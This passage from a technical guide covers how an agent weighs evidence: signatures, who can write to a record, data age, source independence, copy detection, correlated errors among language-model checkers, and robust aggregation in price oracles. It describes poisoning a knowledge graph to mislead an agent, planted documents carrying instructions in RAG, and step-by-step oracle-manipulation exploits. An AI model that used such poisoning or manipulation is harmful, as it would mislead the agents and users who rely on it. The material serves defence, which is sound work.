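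An attestation can prove which code ran but not whether the website was right, and the proof depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. The Foreshadow attack extracted such keys from Intel chips in 2018, and TEE.fail did so on newer servers in 2025, using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the memory. The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server, but an oracle's operator has that access, and the enclave is supposed to guard against operators, among others.

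C2PA, a standard from a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, covers pictures, video and sound. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file, and a hash of the content. If someone alters the file afterwards, the content no longer matches the hash. Honest editors can each add a further signed record of their changes.

The record shows which device or program signed the file and the claims attached to it. A camera will also sign a photograph of a staged explosion or of a screen. In 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found that one camera's multiple-exposure mode could add a valid signature to a picture from elsewhere. A missing record means little, because many websites remove it when someone uploads a file. An agent that rejected every unsigned picture would reject nearly all genuine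 news photographs.

### Who can write to the record

A secure connection to a database shows that the database sent a record, but not how the record got there. The agent therefore needs to know who can write to the database and whether anyone checks what they write.

Sometimes a mistake lets anyone change a source's data. In October 2025, Typus Finance, a trading platform, was attacked through its oracle contract. Move Maverick's *Price manipulation* explains that the contract lacked a line of code to check the sender's authority, so any address could update the prices. In April 2026, Money On Chain, a platform that issues tokens backed by bitcoin, found a flaw in its own oracle system and shut down minting and redemption before anyone exploited the flaw, according to its *Panic Button Activation Incident Report*.

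*Oracle Poisoning*, the study of planted evidence from the opening section, examines the same weakness in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "company A owns company B". An agent queries the graph and reasons from the answer. An attacker can therefore mislead the agent by adding or altering a few links, without touching the agent, its instructions or the connection. Signing the database's replies would not help, because they accurately report what the database contains. The useful defences are limiting who can write to the database, recording who added each link, and keeping old versions so that a sudden change stands out.

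Public registers can have the same problem by design. For most of its history Companies House, the UK's register of companies, had to accept any filing that was properly filled in. In 2013 the businessman Kevin Brewer registered a company and listed Vince Cable, then the minister responsible for the register, as a director without Cable's knowledge. Brewer said he wanted to expose the flaw. The authorities prosecuted him, and in 2018 a court ordered him to pay more than £12,000.

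Since March 2024 the registrar has been able to question, reject and remove information. Since 18 November 2025 new directors, and people who gain control of a company, have had to verify their identity, and existing ones were given a year to do so. Identity verification makes it much harder to register an invented director, or to register a minister without their knowledge. It does not check a small company's accounts, which are still largely self-reported.

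An agent should judge a register field by field rather than as a whole. Some entries can hardly be wrong, because registration makes them true. For example, a UK company exists once the registrar has incorporated it. A director's name is good evidence if the person has verified their identity, and weaker evidence if the entry dates from 2015. The company reports its own profit, so an agent should trust that figure about as much as it trusts the company.

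### How old the information is

On 8 September 2008, shares in United Airlines' parent company fell by 76% in a few minutes on news that it had filed for bankruptcy. The news was true, but it was from 2002, and the company had left bankruptcy in 2006. A Florida newspaper's website had listed the old story among its most popular articles without showing the original date. Google's news software found the story and gave it a current date. An employee of a research firm then found it in a search, and a summary went out to traders on Bloomberg terminals.

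Nasdaq halted trading, and the shares recovered most of the loss but closed 11.2% down. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) found that the price did not return to its normal range until the sixth trading session. Checking authenticity would not have helped, because a real newspaper had published the story. Searching for a few of its sentences would probably have turned up the 2002 original.

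An agent needs to know when a fact was true, but software more often records when it found, calculated or delivered the report. Summer.fi, a platform that pools deposits and invests them, lost about $6.04 million in July 2026 because of this difference. One of its holdings had become largely unrecoverable in November 2025, when the assets behind it collapsed. BlockSec found that the holding's contract kept reporting a value close to the original because nobody had entered the loss. An attacker bought the nearly worthless tokens, transferred them into Summer.fi's pool, where they counted at almost full value, and cashed out at the inflated price. Each valuation was newly calculated from information eight months old, so a limit on the valuations' age would not have caught the error.

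A limit on age does work for prices if it suits the feed's update schedule. Many feeds update when the price has moved by a set percentage, and otherwise at a fixed interval. Chainlink's ether price on Ethereum, for example, has used a threshold of 0.5% and an interval of one hour. An agent that rejected anything older than ten minutes would discard good data whenever the price was steady, while one that accepted anything up to a day old could miss more than 20 failed updates. A limit slightly over an hour is a sensible way to detect that the feed has stopped.

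Whether the price is recent enough for a particular trade is a separate matter, and depends on how fast the asset moves. If price changes are random and steady, the typical change grows with the square root of time. To keep the error within a given tolerance about 95% of the time, the limit is:

maximum age in years = (tolerance / (2 × annual volatility))²

With a tolerance of 1%, and an asset that trades around the clock, this gives:

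| Annual volatility | Maximum age |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 hours |
| 60% | 37 minutes |
| 120% | 9 minutes |

Prices jump when news breaks, so these limits are too loose just when an attacker or a faster trader would benefit from an old price.

An agent also has to tell whether a price is unchanged or has stopped updating. CF Benchmarks' *CALCULATION FAILURE of TrueFi* (2026) is a public notice that the company could not calculate one of its price indices. Eight minutes later, the company announced that it had fixed the problem. In a program that keeps the last value it received, the price would have appeared unchanged. An agent should also check for dates in the future. Halborn reports that the attacker at Ostium signed price reports with future dates. A contract could have rejected those reports by comparing their dates with the current time.

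### What the figure refers to

The Block puts Bonzo Lend's loss at about $9.05 million, which is what the attacker borrowed. A second wallet borrowed about another $1 million while the false price was live, and its owner then contacted Bonzo and promised to return it. Including that money brings the total to roughly $10.06 million. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. An agent that treated them as conflicting reports and averaged them would get $9.56 million, which is wrong under either definition. Differences of definition, along with old data, also explain much of the disagreement that researchers have found among stock websites.

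Misread units cause larger errors. Before the attack, SAUCE traded at about 0.2 HBAR. HBAR, Hedera's own currency, was worth about $0.07, so the dollar price of SAUCE was 0.2 × 0.07 = $0.014. An agent that read 0.2 as dollars would have overvalued the token by a factor of about 14. Smart contracts usually store prices as whole numbers with an agreed number of decimal places, so an agent can also misplace the decimal point. The attacker's false price was a 1 followed by 30 zeros. If the last 18 digits were decimals, as is common, that means a trillion HBAR per token, which fits Bonzo's statement that the price was wrong by about 12 orders of magnitude.

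Names are also unreliable identifiers. In March 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended trading in Zoom Technologies, a little-known company whose shares had soared as investors confused it with Zoom Video Communications. A model reading headlines could make the same mistake. It is safer to match companies by registration number, securities by their official identifier and tokens by contract address, and not to act when only a name is available.

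### The checks in order

1. Verify the signature with a key obtained from the publisher beforehand, never one that came with the message. Reject empty or zero values first.
2. Confirm that the signer has authority over this particular data, and find out how many signers an attacker would have to compromise.
3. For a record, find out who can write to it and who checks the entries.
4. Establish when the fact was true. Reject reports that are too old for the purpose or dated in the future.
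5. Match the unit, the definition and the identifier to the question.
6. Compare the value with a recent one, and pause if the difference is implausible.

A report can pass all of these checks and still be false, like the US energy secretary's post about the tanker escort. A company can sign a false invoice with its own key, and a tampered-with sensor can put a valid signature on wrong readings.

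## Finding out how many independent sources there are

An authentic report can still be false, so an agent will usually look for a second source. How much the second source helps depends on how independent it is of the first. Two sources are independent if an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely.

Suppose five sources answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If they are independent, the majority answer is right 94% of the time. If three of them copy a fourth, those four always give the same answer, so the majority is right only when the original is, which is 80% of the time. Even two copiers would have this effect, because three identical answers out of five are already a majority.

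Copying does more harm when the event is rare. The example in the opening section was an event with a 1% probability and a report nine times more likely if the event happened than if it didn't. One such report raises the probability to 8%. A second independent report raises it to 45%, and a third to 88%. If the second and third are copies of the first, the probability stays at 8%.

Most real sources fall somewhere between full independence and exact copying. A standard formula from statistics estimates how many independent sources a group is worth:

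effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. The value of r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The formula comes from averaging, where independent errors partly cancel out and correlated errors cancel less.

| Correlation between errors | 5 sources are worth | 20 sources are worth | Any number is worth at most |
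|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

The limit in the last column is 1/r, so after the first few sources, a different kind of source is much better than another of the same kind.

The formula is only a rough guide to voting. In the example with three copiers, it gives an effective number of about 1.5, though the vote is no better than a single source. It also uses only correlations between pairs of sources, and Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that these can't determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, if three sources are each wrong 20% of the time and no two are correlated, all three could be wrong together anywhere from never to 4% of the time. If they were fully independent, this would happen 0.8% of the time.

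### Stock prices and flight times in 2011

In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2012) measured how much copying matters on real websites. They collected data from 55 stock websites in July 2011 and 38 flight websites that December, choosing these subjects because they expected the data to be fairly clean. For each of 1,000 stocks, they recorded 16 details, such as the last price and the dividend, an hour after the market closed each weekday. For each of 1,200 flights a day, they recorded six details, such as the gate and the arrival time.

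The stock sites disagreed on 83% of the figures and the flight sites on 39%, even though the researchers ignored small differences. They traced the causes by hand for only 25 stock figures and 25 flight figures, so the percentages below are approximate.

| Cause of disagreement | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Different definitions | 46% | 33% |
| Out-of-date data | 34% | 11% |
| Plain error | 11% | 56% |
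| Stock symbol matched to the wrong company | 6% | – |
| Wrong unit (76 billion for 76 million) | one case | – |

One site, StockSmart, had stopped updating on 1 June but went on showing its old figures, only 6% of which were correct. Leaving it out raised the share of figures on which all the sites agreed from 17% to 37%.

The simplest way to settle a disagreement between sites is to take the value that the most sites give. On the day that Li and colleagues examined most closely, this method gave the right value for 90.8% of the stock figures and 86.4% of the flight figures. But some sites' figures were copies. Eleven stock sites had the same layout and nearly identical figures because they all got their data from Financial Content, and two others had merged. The flight sites included five groups that shared data, 16 sites in all.

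When the researchers kept only one site from each group, voting improved to .923 for stocks and .927 for flights. Removing the copies eliminated nearly half the errors on flights but only about a sixth on stocks. Copying Financial Content did little damage because its data was 92% accurate, while the two largest groups of flight sites were only 71% and 53% accurate.

Li and colleagues also tried 15 other, more elaborate methods, most of which give more weight to sites that seem more accurate. A later section explains how to estimate accuracy. The table shows the share of correct answers on the one day and on average over the month.

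| Method | Stocks, one day | Stocks, month | Flights, one day | Flights, month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | .908 | .922 | .864 | .887 |
| Worst of the 15 | .764 | .797 | .708 | .639 |
| Best of the 15 | .930 | .941 | .943 | .987 |
| The one that detects copying | .892 | .884 | .943 | .987 |

On that one day, no method beat the simple vote on both stocks and flights. Many did worse than the vote on flights because they counted agreement between sites as evidence of accuracy, and so gave more weight to sites that copied one another. Most methods did best with about five stock sites or nine flight sites, and got worse as the researchers added the rest.

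These numbers depend on what counted as the truth. For stocks, the truth was whatever most of five popular financial sites reported, so an error they shared would have counted as correct. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) also argues that answer keys of this kind cover too little of the data to rank the methods fairly. The improvement from removing copies in the flight data seems too large for these two problems to explain, but the exact ranking of the methods may be unreliable.

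### How to detect copying

Li and colleagues could identify most of the groups because the sites named their supplier or embedded another site's search form. Other sites hide their copying but leave traces of it in their data. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) explains how to find these copiers.

The method relies on the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two good sources will often agree on the right answer without any contact, so a shared true value is weak evidence of copying. But they are unlikely to pick the same wrong answer by chance. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its values. Two independent sources are then both wrong 4% of the time, and give the same wrong answer 0.04% of the time. If one copies the other, they share a wrong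 answer about 16% of the time, which is 400 times as often. The same reasoning gives a multiplier for each kind of observation:

| What two sources report about one item | The odds of copying are multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The same true value | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 400 |
| Different values | 0.2 |

To use these multipliers, the program has to know which values are false, and this is what it is trying to find out. It therefore works in rounds:

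1. Estimate the chance of copying for every pair of sources from the values they share. This first estimate is rough, because any shared value might be true or false.
2. Count the votes for each value, and reduce the vote of any source that may have copied. If three sources give a value, and each pair has a 40% chance of copying, they count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46 votes.
3. Accept the value with the most votes as true for now.
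4. Estimate the chances of copying again, now that some of the shared values look false, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list where five database researchers work. Sources D and E copied C, with a few changes. A simple vote gets these three researchers wrong:

| Researcher | A (all correct) | B | C, D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
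| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington |

In the first round, the program also gives an 87% probability that A and B are copiers, because they agree on three of the five researchers. Once it provisionally accepts those shared values as true, that probability falls to 18%, while the probability for C, D and E stays above 95%. C, D and E now count as only 1.25 votes for Washington, against 1.85 for Google. The method now gets DeWitt's and Halevy's affiliations right but still gets Carey's wrong, since A and B disagree about him. It gets Carey's right too when it takes the sources' accuracy into account.

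The example also shows a weakness in the basic method, which assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. In practice, some are much more common than others. The three wrong answers here are all former employers, so three independent sources that hadn't updated their lists would look just like copiers. A similar problem explains the poor result on stocks in the table above. The program treated slightly different figures as false and classified sites that shared a rounded number as copiers.

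Dong and colleagues compared the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 100 books. A simple vote among the stores was right for 71 books, and allowing for copying between stores raised this to 83. Adding estimates of each store's accuracy and treating similar names as partial matches raised it to 89.

They also tested deliberate deception by adding liars to a simulated group of 25 sources. Even 1,000 liars could not change any answer if they copied everything from one another. But when the liars copied only half of their other values and filled in the rest at random, six were enough to change one. Copy detection is therefore good at finding careless copying, but much worse at finding people who know about it and hide their copying.

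The basic version takes a lot of computing because it compares every pair of sources on every item in every round. With 55 sources and 16,000 items, that means up to 24 million comparisons a round, and doubling the number of sources roughly quadruples the work. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) reports that the basic version took more than three hours on data from 3,182 bookstores. The paper's faster program took eight seconds, and it gave nearly the same results on the smaller data sets used to compare the two. It starts with the shared values most likely to be false and skips pairs of sources that share nothing suspicious.

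A lack of data is therefore now a more likely obstacle than computing time. An agent may have found six web pages about one question and have no history for any of them. Copy detection suits sources that the agent uses repeatedly, such as price feeds and company databases.

### Circular reporting and shared suppliers

Intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when one piece of information reaches them by several routes and seems to confirm itself. In a well-known case before the Iraq war, the CIA reported on 15 October 2001 that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. A second report on 5 February 2002 added details, including what was supposedly the agreement's exact text. Both reports came from one foreign government's intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq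 Attempted to Obtain Uranium*.

In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the deal, which an analyst could easily have taken as further confirmation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, examined copies in early 2003 and immediately recognised them as forgeries. The documents had forged signatures and wrong job titles, and one dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that its earlier reports had come from the same forgeries. The news site Talking Points Memo noted from a Senate report that many of the other agencies' reports about Niger also had the same origin.

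The second report was persuasive because it was more detailed than the first, but extra detail shows only that someone had a fuller copy of the story. The agencies also couldn't easily see that the reports had a common origin, because intelligence services conceal their sources even from allies. In February 2002, the CIA looked for separate evidence by sending a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract. His statement was probably independent of the documents, but not necessarily reliable. The CIA warned that Wilson's contacts knew their remarks might reach the US government and may have wanted to influence it.

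News spreads in a similar way. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) lists the false report of United Airlines' second bankruptcy among its examples of falsehoods that spread across the web. Repetition easily misleads language models, since even printing the same table twice can change which source they believe.

Price feeds can also have a hidden common origin, as the eleven stock sites did. Two oracles might both get the price of a little-traded token from the exchange where most of its trading takes place. Anyone who can move the price on that exchange can then move both feeds. The oracles may still be independent in other ways. If they use different contracts to verify signatures, comparing them would expose a forged price like the one that emptied Bonzo Lend. Before counting two feeds as two sources, an agent should therefore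 ask which single failure could make both wrong.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Agents often use a second language model to check the first, or ask several models and take the majority answer. Both methods assume that the models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this assumption with nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so by the formula above the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

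When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Agreement is therefore informative, but nine independent models of this quality would almost never all give the same wrong answer. The test counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Kohli estimates that question difficulty explains only a small part of the shortfall.

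Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which model was right.

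Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Chen tested 67 newer and older models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Some of the 17 may have had a faulty answer key, which would also make every model appear wrong.

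A common recommendation is to choose a checker from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this can help less than it seems to. If two checkers each accept a share p of false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

share of false claims that both accept = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

When each checker's error rate (p) is 20% and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.3, both checkers accept 8.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this to 7.2%, but lowering each checker's error rate to 10% reduces it to 3.7%. Choosing a more accurate checker can therefore help more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the other's.

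Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models, using small classifiers that classify a claim from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Chen found, however, that among models of equal quality, a mixed group did better than a group with highly correlated errors.

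A second model is most useful to an agent when it examines evidence the first model hasn't seen. If both models read the same forged document, their agreement is little evidence that the document is genuine. A second model that searches the company register can find evidence the first one lacked.

### Testing for independence

No single test can prove that two sources are independent, but several can reveal that they are not.

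| Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Ask each source where it got the information | Sources that don't know or won't say |
| Compare their past errors | Disguised copying, and copiers of a good source, which have few errors to share |
| Look for the same wording, typing errors, rounding or page layout | A copier that rewrites the text, which language models have made cheap |
| See whether they update, freeze or fail at the same times | A shared supplier that has not failed yet |
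| Look for another kind of evidence, such as a bank record to check an invoice | Two records that both rely on the same earlier statement |
| Ask two models about a claim and its opposite | Cases where both models consistently believe the false claim |

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two, so asking about the models' origins would not have revealed this overlap.

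The last test in the table, from Gorbett and colleagues, needs no answer key. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error. In the models' written answers, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the data.

An agent will often still be unsure after these tests. It can then use a probability of copying instead of deciding whether one source copied the other. The table uses the earlier example of the 1% event and two matching reports, and assumes that a copier repeats the first report.

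| Chance that the second report is a copy | Probability of the event after both reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 100% | 8% |

Even a 10% chance that the second source copied the first removes much of the second report's value. If the first report is false, a copier repeats the error every time, while an independent source would make it only one time in ten.

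## Combining several reports into one

Once an agent has discounted the copies, it usually still has several reports that don't quite agree. It needs an aggregation rule to turn them into one value it can act on. Suppose five sources quote a price as 99, 100, 100, 101 and 1,000. The mean is 1,400 / 5 = 280, which is far from every quote. The median, the middle value when the quotes are in order, is 100.

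The median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as fewer than half of all the reports are bad. Tolerating b bad reports therefore takes at least 2b + 1 reports in total, which is three for one bad report and five for two. With only two reports, the median is their average, so quotes of $1 and $1,000 give $500.50.

A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of reports from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end of the five quotes gives (100 + 100 + 101) / 3 = 100.33. This uses more of the good reports than the median does, which helps when their errors are small and random.

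A weighted median gives some sources more influence than others and picks the value with half of the total weight on either side. EO, an oracle service, points out that the result stays within the range of the honest reports if honest reporters hold most of the weight. But one source with 60% of the weight decides the answer alone.

| Rule | Bad reports it tolerates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | Until the reports arrive |
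| Median | Fewer than half | Until enough reports arrive |
| Trimmed mean, dropping k from each end | k | Until enough reports arrive |
| Weighted median | Any number with less than half the weight | Until enough weight arrives |
| Average over time | Brief and moderate errors | About half the averaging period |

These rules all assume that honest reports cluster around one true value. If three shops quote a price with tax and three quote it without, the median falls between the two groups and matches no quote. *SoK* recommends using the most common value when reports form two clusters like this.

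### Averaging over time

The effect of a price spike on a time-weighted average depends on the spike's size and length. Suppose someone pushes a price to ten times its true level for 12 seconds, the length of one Ethereum block. A 30-minute average rises by 9 × 12 / 1,800, or 6%.

An extreme spike can still distort the average. If the price is 8,306 times too high for the same 12 seconds, the average ends up 56 times too high. A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the prices, rises by only 6%, because 8,306 to the power of 12 / 1,800 is 1.06. Uniswap, a large exchange that runs on Ethereum, lets programs calculate this kind of average from its prices.

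The drawback of averaging prices over time is delay. When a price rises or falls steadily, a 30-minute average runs 15 minutes behind it. A lender using that average would overvalue falling collateral, and anyone who knows the current price could take advantage of the difference.

An average over time also needs enough trades. In February 2026 the lending pool YieldBlox lost more than $10 million through an oracle that averaged prices weighted by trading volume. MEXC's *YieldBlox $10M Exploit* (2026) describes how one abnormal trade raised the price of the USTRY token from about $1 to $106. No one else traded it during the averaging period, so that trade dominated the average.

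### A decentralised price feed, step by step

Chainlink, the largest oracle service, takes medians at two levels. Commercial suppliers first combine prices from many exchanges (Chainlink, 2020). Each node, a computer run by one of the network's operators, then takes the median of several suppliers' prices, and the network takes the median of the nodes' results. The nodes do most of this work among themselves, in a procedure called Off-Chain Reporting, and send only the result to the blockchain.

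The feed for the price of ether in dollars has 31 nodes. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Is Not Enough*, describe how one round works:

1. One node, the leader, asks all the nodes for the price.
2. Each node gets a price from its suppliers, signs it and sends it to the leader.
3. When the leader has 21 prices, it waits briefly for any late ones. It then sorts the prices and sends the list, with the signatures, to every node.
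4. Each node checks the signatures, and signs the list if the price has moved by more than 0.5% since the last update or an hour has passed.
5. With 11 of these signatures the report is complete. The leader sends it to the nodes, which also pass it to one another in case some miss the leader's message.
6. The nodes try to deliver the report to a contract on the blockchain, in a staggered order so that they don't all pay to send the same one. The contract verifies the signatures and stores the median.

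If the leader makes no progress, another node replaces it.

*Chainlink Off-chain Reporting Protocol* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2021) assumes that fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty, meaning that they lie, have a bug or break the rules in any other way. A median can tolerate almost half of its reports being bad, but the limit here is lower because the leader can't distinguish a slow node from a dead one. If there are 31 nodes, ten might never reply, so the leader has to be able to go ahead with 21. But the ten missing nodes might be honest and merely slow, while ten of the 21 that replied are lying. The other 11 prices are honest, which is just enough for a majority.

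If too many nodes crash or lose their connection, the network may stop publishing, but it should not publish a price outside the honest range. Breidenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a software error that takes down every node at once. The procedure also does not check whether the nodes' suppliers are independent of one another.

Taking the median has protected against some extreme errors in practice. Zhai and colleagues found a round in which two nodes reported ether at about $27 billion while the other prices were all between $3,861 and $3,892. The published median was unaffected, whereas the mean would have been about $1.7 billion.

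### Small lies that a median lets through

The procedure guarantees only that the published price lies between the lowest and highest honest prices. To measure how wide that range is, Zhai and colleagues collected 84,097 of the feed's reports from March 2021 to June 2025 and removed those that were incomplete or contained obvious errors. In about nine out of ten rounds, the honest prices were within 1% of each other. In the most turbulent round, they ranged from $3,076.76 to $3,510.31, a spread of 13.13%.

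Ten colluding nodes can exploit this spread by all reporting a very high price. Their false values fill the top of the list and move the median towards the higher honest prices, although the contract never publishes the false price itself. In a list of 31, the median moves up by about seven places on average. A dishonest leader can also leave out the ten lowest prices and claim they never arrived, which moves the median almost to the highest honest price.

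Zhai and colleagues simulated both cases on the real data. The table shows how far ten colluding nodes could raise the price, averaged over different choices of the ten nodes.

| | Largest shift in any round | Exceeded in 1 round in 100 | Exceeded in 1 round in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest leader | 3.57% | 0.55% | 0.17% |
| Dishonest leader | 8.47% | 1.58% | 0.49% |

Most of the time, then, the colluders could move the price by less than the 0.5% that the feed ignores. They would gain more by waiting for a turbulent minute, which is also when lenders seize and sell collateral that no longer covers its loan. In the most turbulent round, a false price could have given the buyers of that collateral up to 175 extra ether, about $565,000, from 13 loans. These figures come from simulations. Chainlink also chooses the node operators itself, so recruiting ten of them would not be easy.

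Zhai and colleagues propose a variant of the trimmed mean. If the network has to tolerate f faulty nodes, the contract drops the f highest and f lowest prices, then averages every f-th price among the rest. With 31 nodes, five of them faulty, the highest and lowest final prices that the faulty nodes could produce differ by at most a quarter of the range of honest prices. The median has no such limit, and the new rule takes only about 5% more computation. However, it works only if fewer than about a quarter of the nodes are faulty, so a network that adopted it would tolerate fewer faulty nodes.

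### Publishing the uncertainty as well

Pyth Network, a rival oracle, asks each of its data providers, called publishers, for a price and a margin of error. Pyth Network's *A Proposal for Price Feed Aggregation* gives each publisher three votes: one at its price, one at the price minus the margin, and one at the price plus the margin. The combined price is the median of all the votes.

Suppose one publisher reports $101 ± 1 and another $110 ± 10. The six votes are 100, 100, 101, 102, 110 and 120, and their median is $101.50. An ordinary median of the two prices would be $105.50, so the method favours the more precise publisher. Pyth also publishes a confidence interval, which is the larger of the distances from the median to the 25th and 75th percentiles of the votes. In this example it is about $8.50.

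The method tolerates under 25% bad publishers, compared with under 50% for an ordinary median. Suppose a quarter of the publishers put all three of their votes far too high. If the honest publishers have wide margins, one of each honest publisher's three votes is also above the true price. Half of all the votes are then too high, so the median is no longer reliable.

The interval is probably more useful to an agent than the better price. Given precise quotes of $1 and $1,000, Pyth's rule would still produce a price of about $500, but with an interval of $500 on either side, so a program could easily recognise that the price is useless.

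A narrow interval is less informative. According to Pyth Network's *Understanding Price Data*, which covers the company's current professional service, the interval measures disagreement among publishers, not price differences between markets. If every publisher follows the same manipulated market, the interval can be narrow and the price badly wrong.

### Three ways the combined price has gone wrong

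In the Synthetix case from the opening section, the oracle had only two live sources for the Korean won, and one was wrong. A trading program found the error and made more than $1 billion on paper in less than an hour. Synthetix then stopped the feed, and the program's owner agreed to reverse the trades for a reward.

*SoK* instead describes the incident as an attack that cost Synthetix several million dollars. CoinDesk (2019) supports Synthetix's version, in which no funds were lost, but it relies on statements by Synthetix's own people, so it is hardly an independent source. In both accounts, nothing in the system stopped the oracle from publishing a price based on only two sources.

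Nostra, a lending platform, lost about $3.5 million in September 2026 because its oracle apparently combined two prices that should never have gone together. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) reconstructs the attack from several researchers' findings:

1. The attacker created a new trading pool for Nostra's own token, NSTR, and put in about 1.5 units of a bitcoin-backed token.
2. A small purchase in this nearly empty pool raised its quoted price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99.
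3. A market-data service seems to have picked up the quote and passed it to Pragma, the oracle that Nostra used.
4. Pragma reportedly blended it with a good quote from about 11 minutes earlier, and the result was about 8,306 times too high.
5. The attacker borrowed $3.5 million against tokens worth about $421.

The numbers fit a plain average. Half of $99 is $49.50, and dividing that by 8,306 gives a true price of about $0.006. So the oracle may well have averaged its sources, as Synthetix's did seven years earlier. A much simpler check would also have stopped the loan, since all the NSTR in circulation was worth only about $550,000.

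Pragma says it had warned Nostra that the feed was high-risk. Nostra also had a warning in March 2025, when its oracle overstated the value of two other tokens about threefold and the platform admitted it had no fallback source.

Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform, shows the limits of aggregation most clearly, because its oracle reported the market price correctly. In October 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, used two accounts to take opposite sides of a large bet on the platform's token, MNGO. He bought MNGO on the exchanges the oracle followed until its price had risen more than tenfold, then borrowed against the winning account's enormous profit. CoinLab's *DeFi price oracles explained* puts the amount borrowed at $110 million.

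Taking the median of several exchanges doesn't prevent this if the attacker can afford to buy on most of them. A time-weighted average would have helped somewhat by forcing Eisenberg to keep the price up for longer. A similar attack in September 2026 was even larger. According to Rekt, the attacker raised the price of a token belonging to the lender Tectonic about 300-fold and borrowed $120.4 million. Cronos, the blockchain Tectonic ran on, recovered most of the money by undoing 10,961 blocks of transactions.

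### How much of the damage comes from prices

A study of flash-loan attacks suggests that price manipulation has become a smaller part of the problem. A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower repays within the same transaction, so an attacker can briefly use a huge sum at almost no cost. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* that researchers counted 72 such attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion. They divided the attacks into those that manipulated a price feed and those that exploited flaws in a platform's own logic.

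| Period | Share of losses from manipulated prices | Share from flaws in the platform's logic |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 to January 2022 | 72% | 28% |
| February 2022 to July 2024 | 45% | 55% |

Flash loans accounted for only 18% of the $6.568 billion that attackers took from decentralised finance over the period, so these shares can't be applied to all losses. The Mango attack fell within the period but didn't involve a flash loan. The largest single attack in the study cost $197 million, so a few cases could account for much of the change. The most recent data is also more than two years old. The study does show that a better price feed would not have prevented a large share of the losses, but the attack on Tectonic shows that price manipulation can still cost more than $100 million at once.

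### Combining documents instead of numbers

Text documents have no median. The closest equivalent is a vote among them, but a language model that reads all the documents together doesn't count each one as a separate vote. A single document can change how the model treats the others, for instance by containing a claim that they are mistaken.

In RobustRAG, a method Xiang, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, the model answers the question from each document separately, and a program then combines the answers. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model documents to answer from.) A planted document can contain anything, including instructions to the model, but it affects only one of the separate answers.

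The guarantee is easiest to see with a simple vote. Suppose that seven of ten documents lead to answer A, two lead to B and one gives no answer. An attacker who replaces a document that supports A takes one vote from A and adds one to B, so A's lead of five falls by two. After two replacements A still wins by 5 to 4, but after three it loses by 4 to 5. In general:

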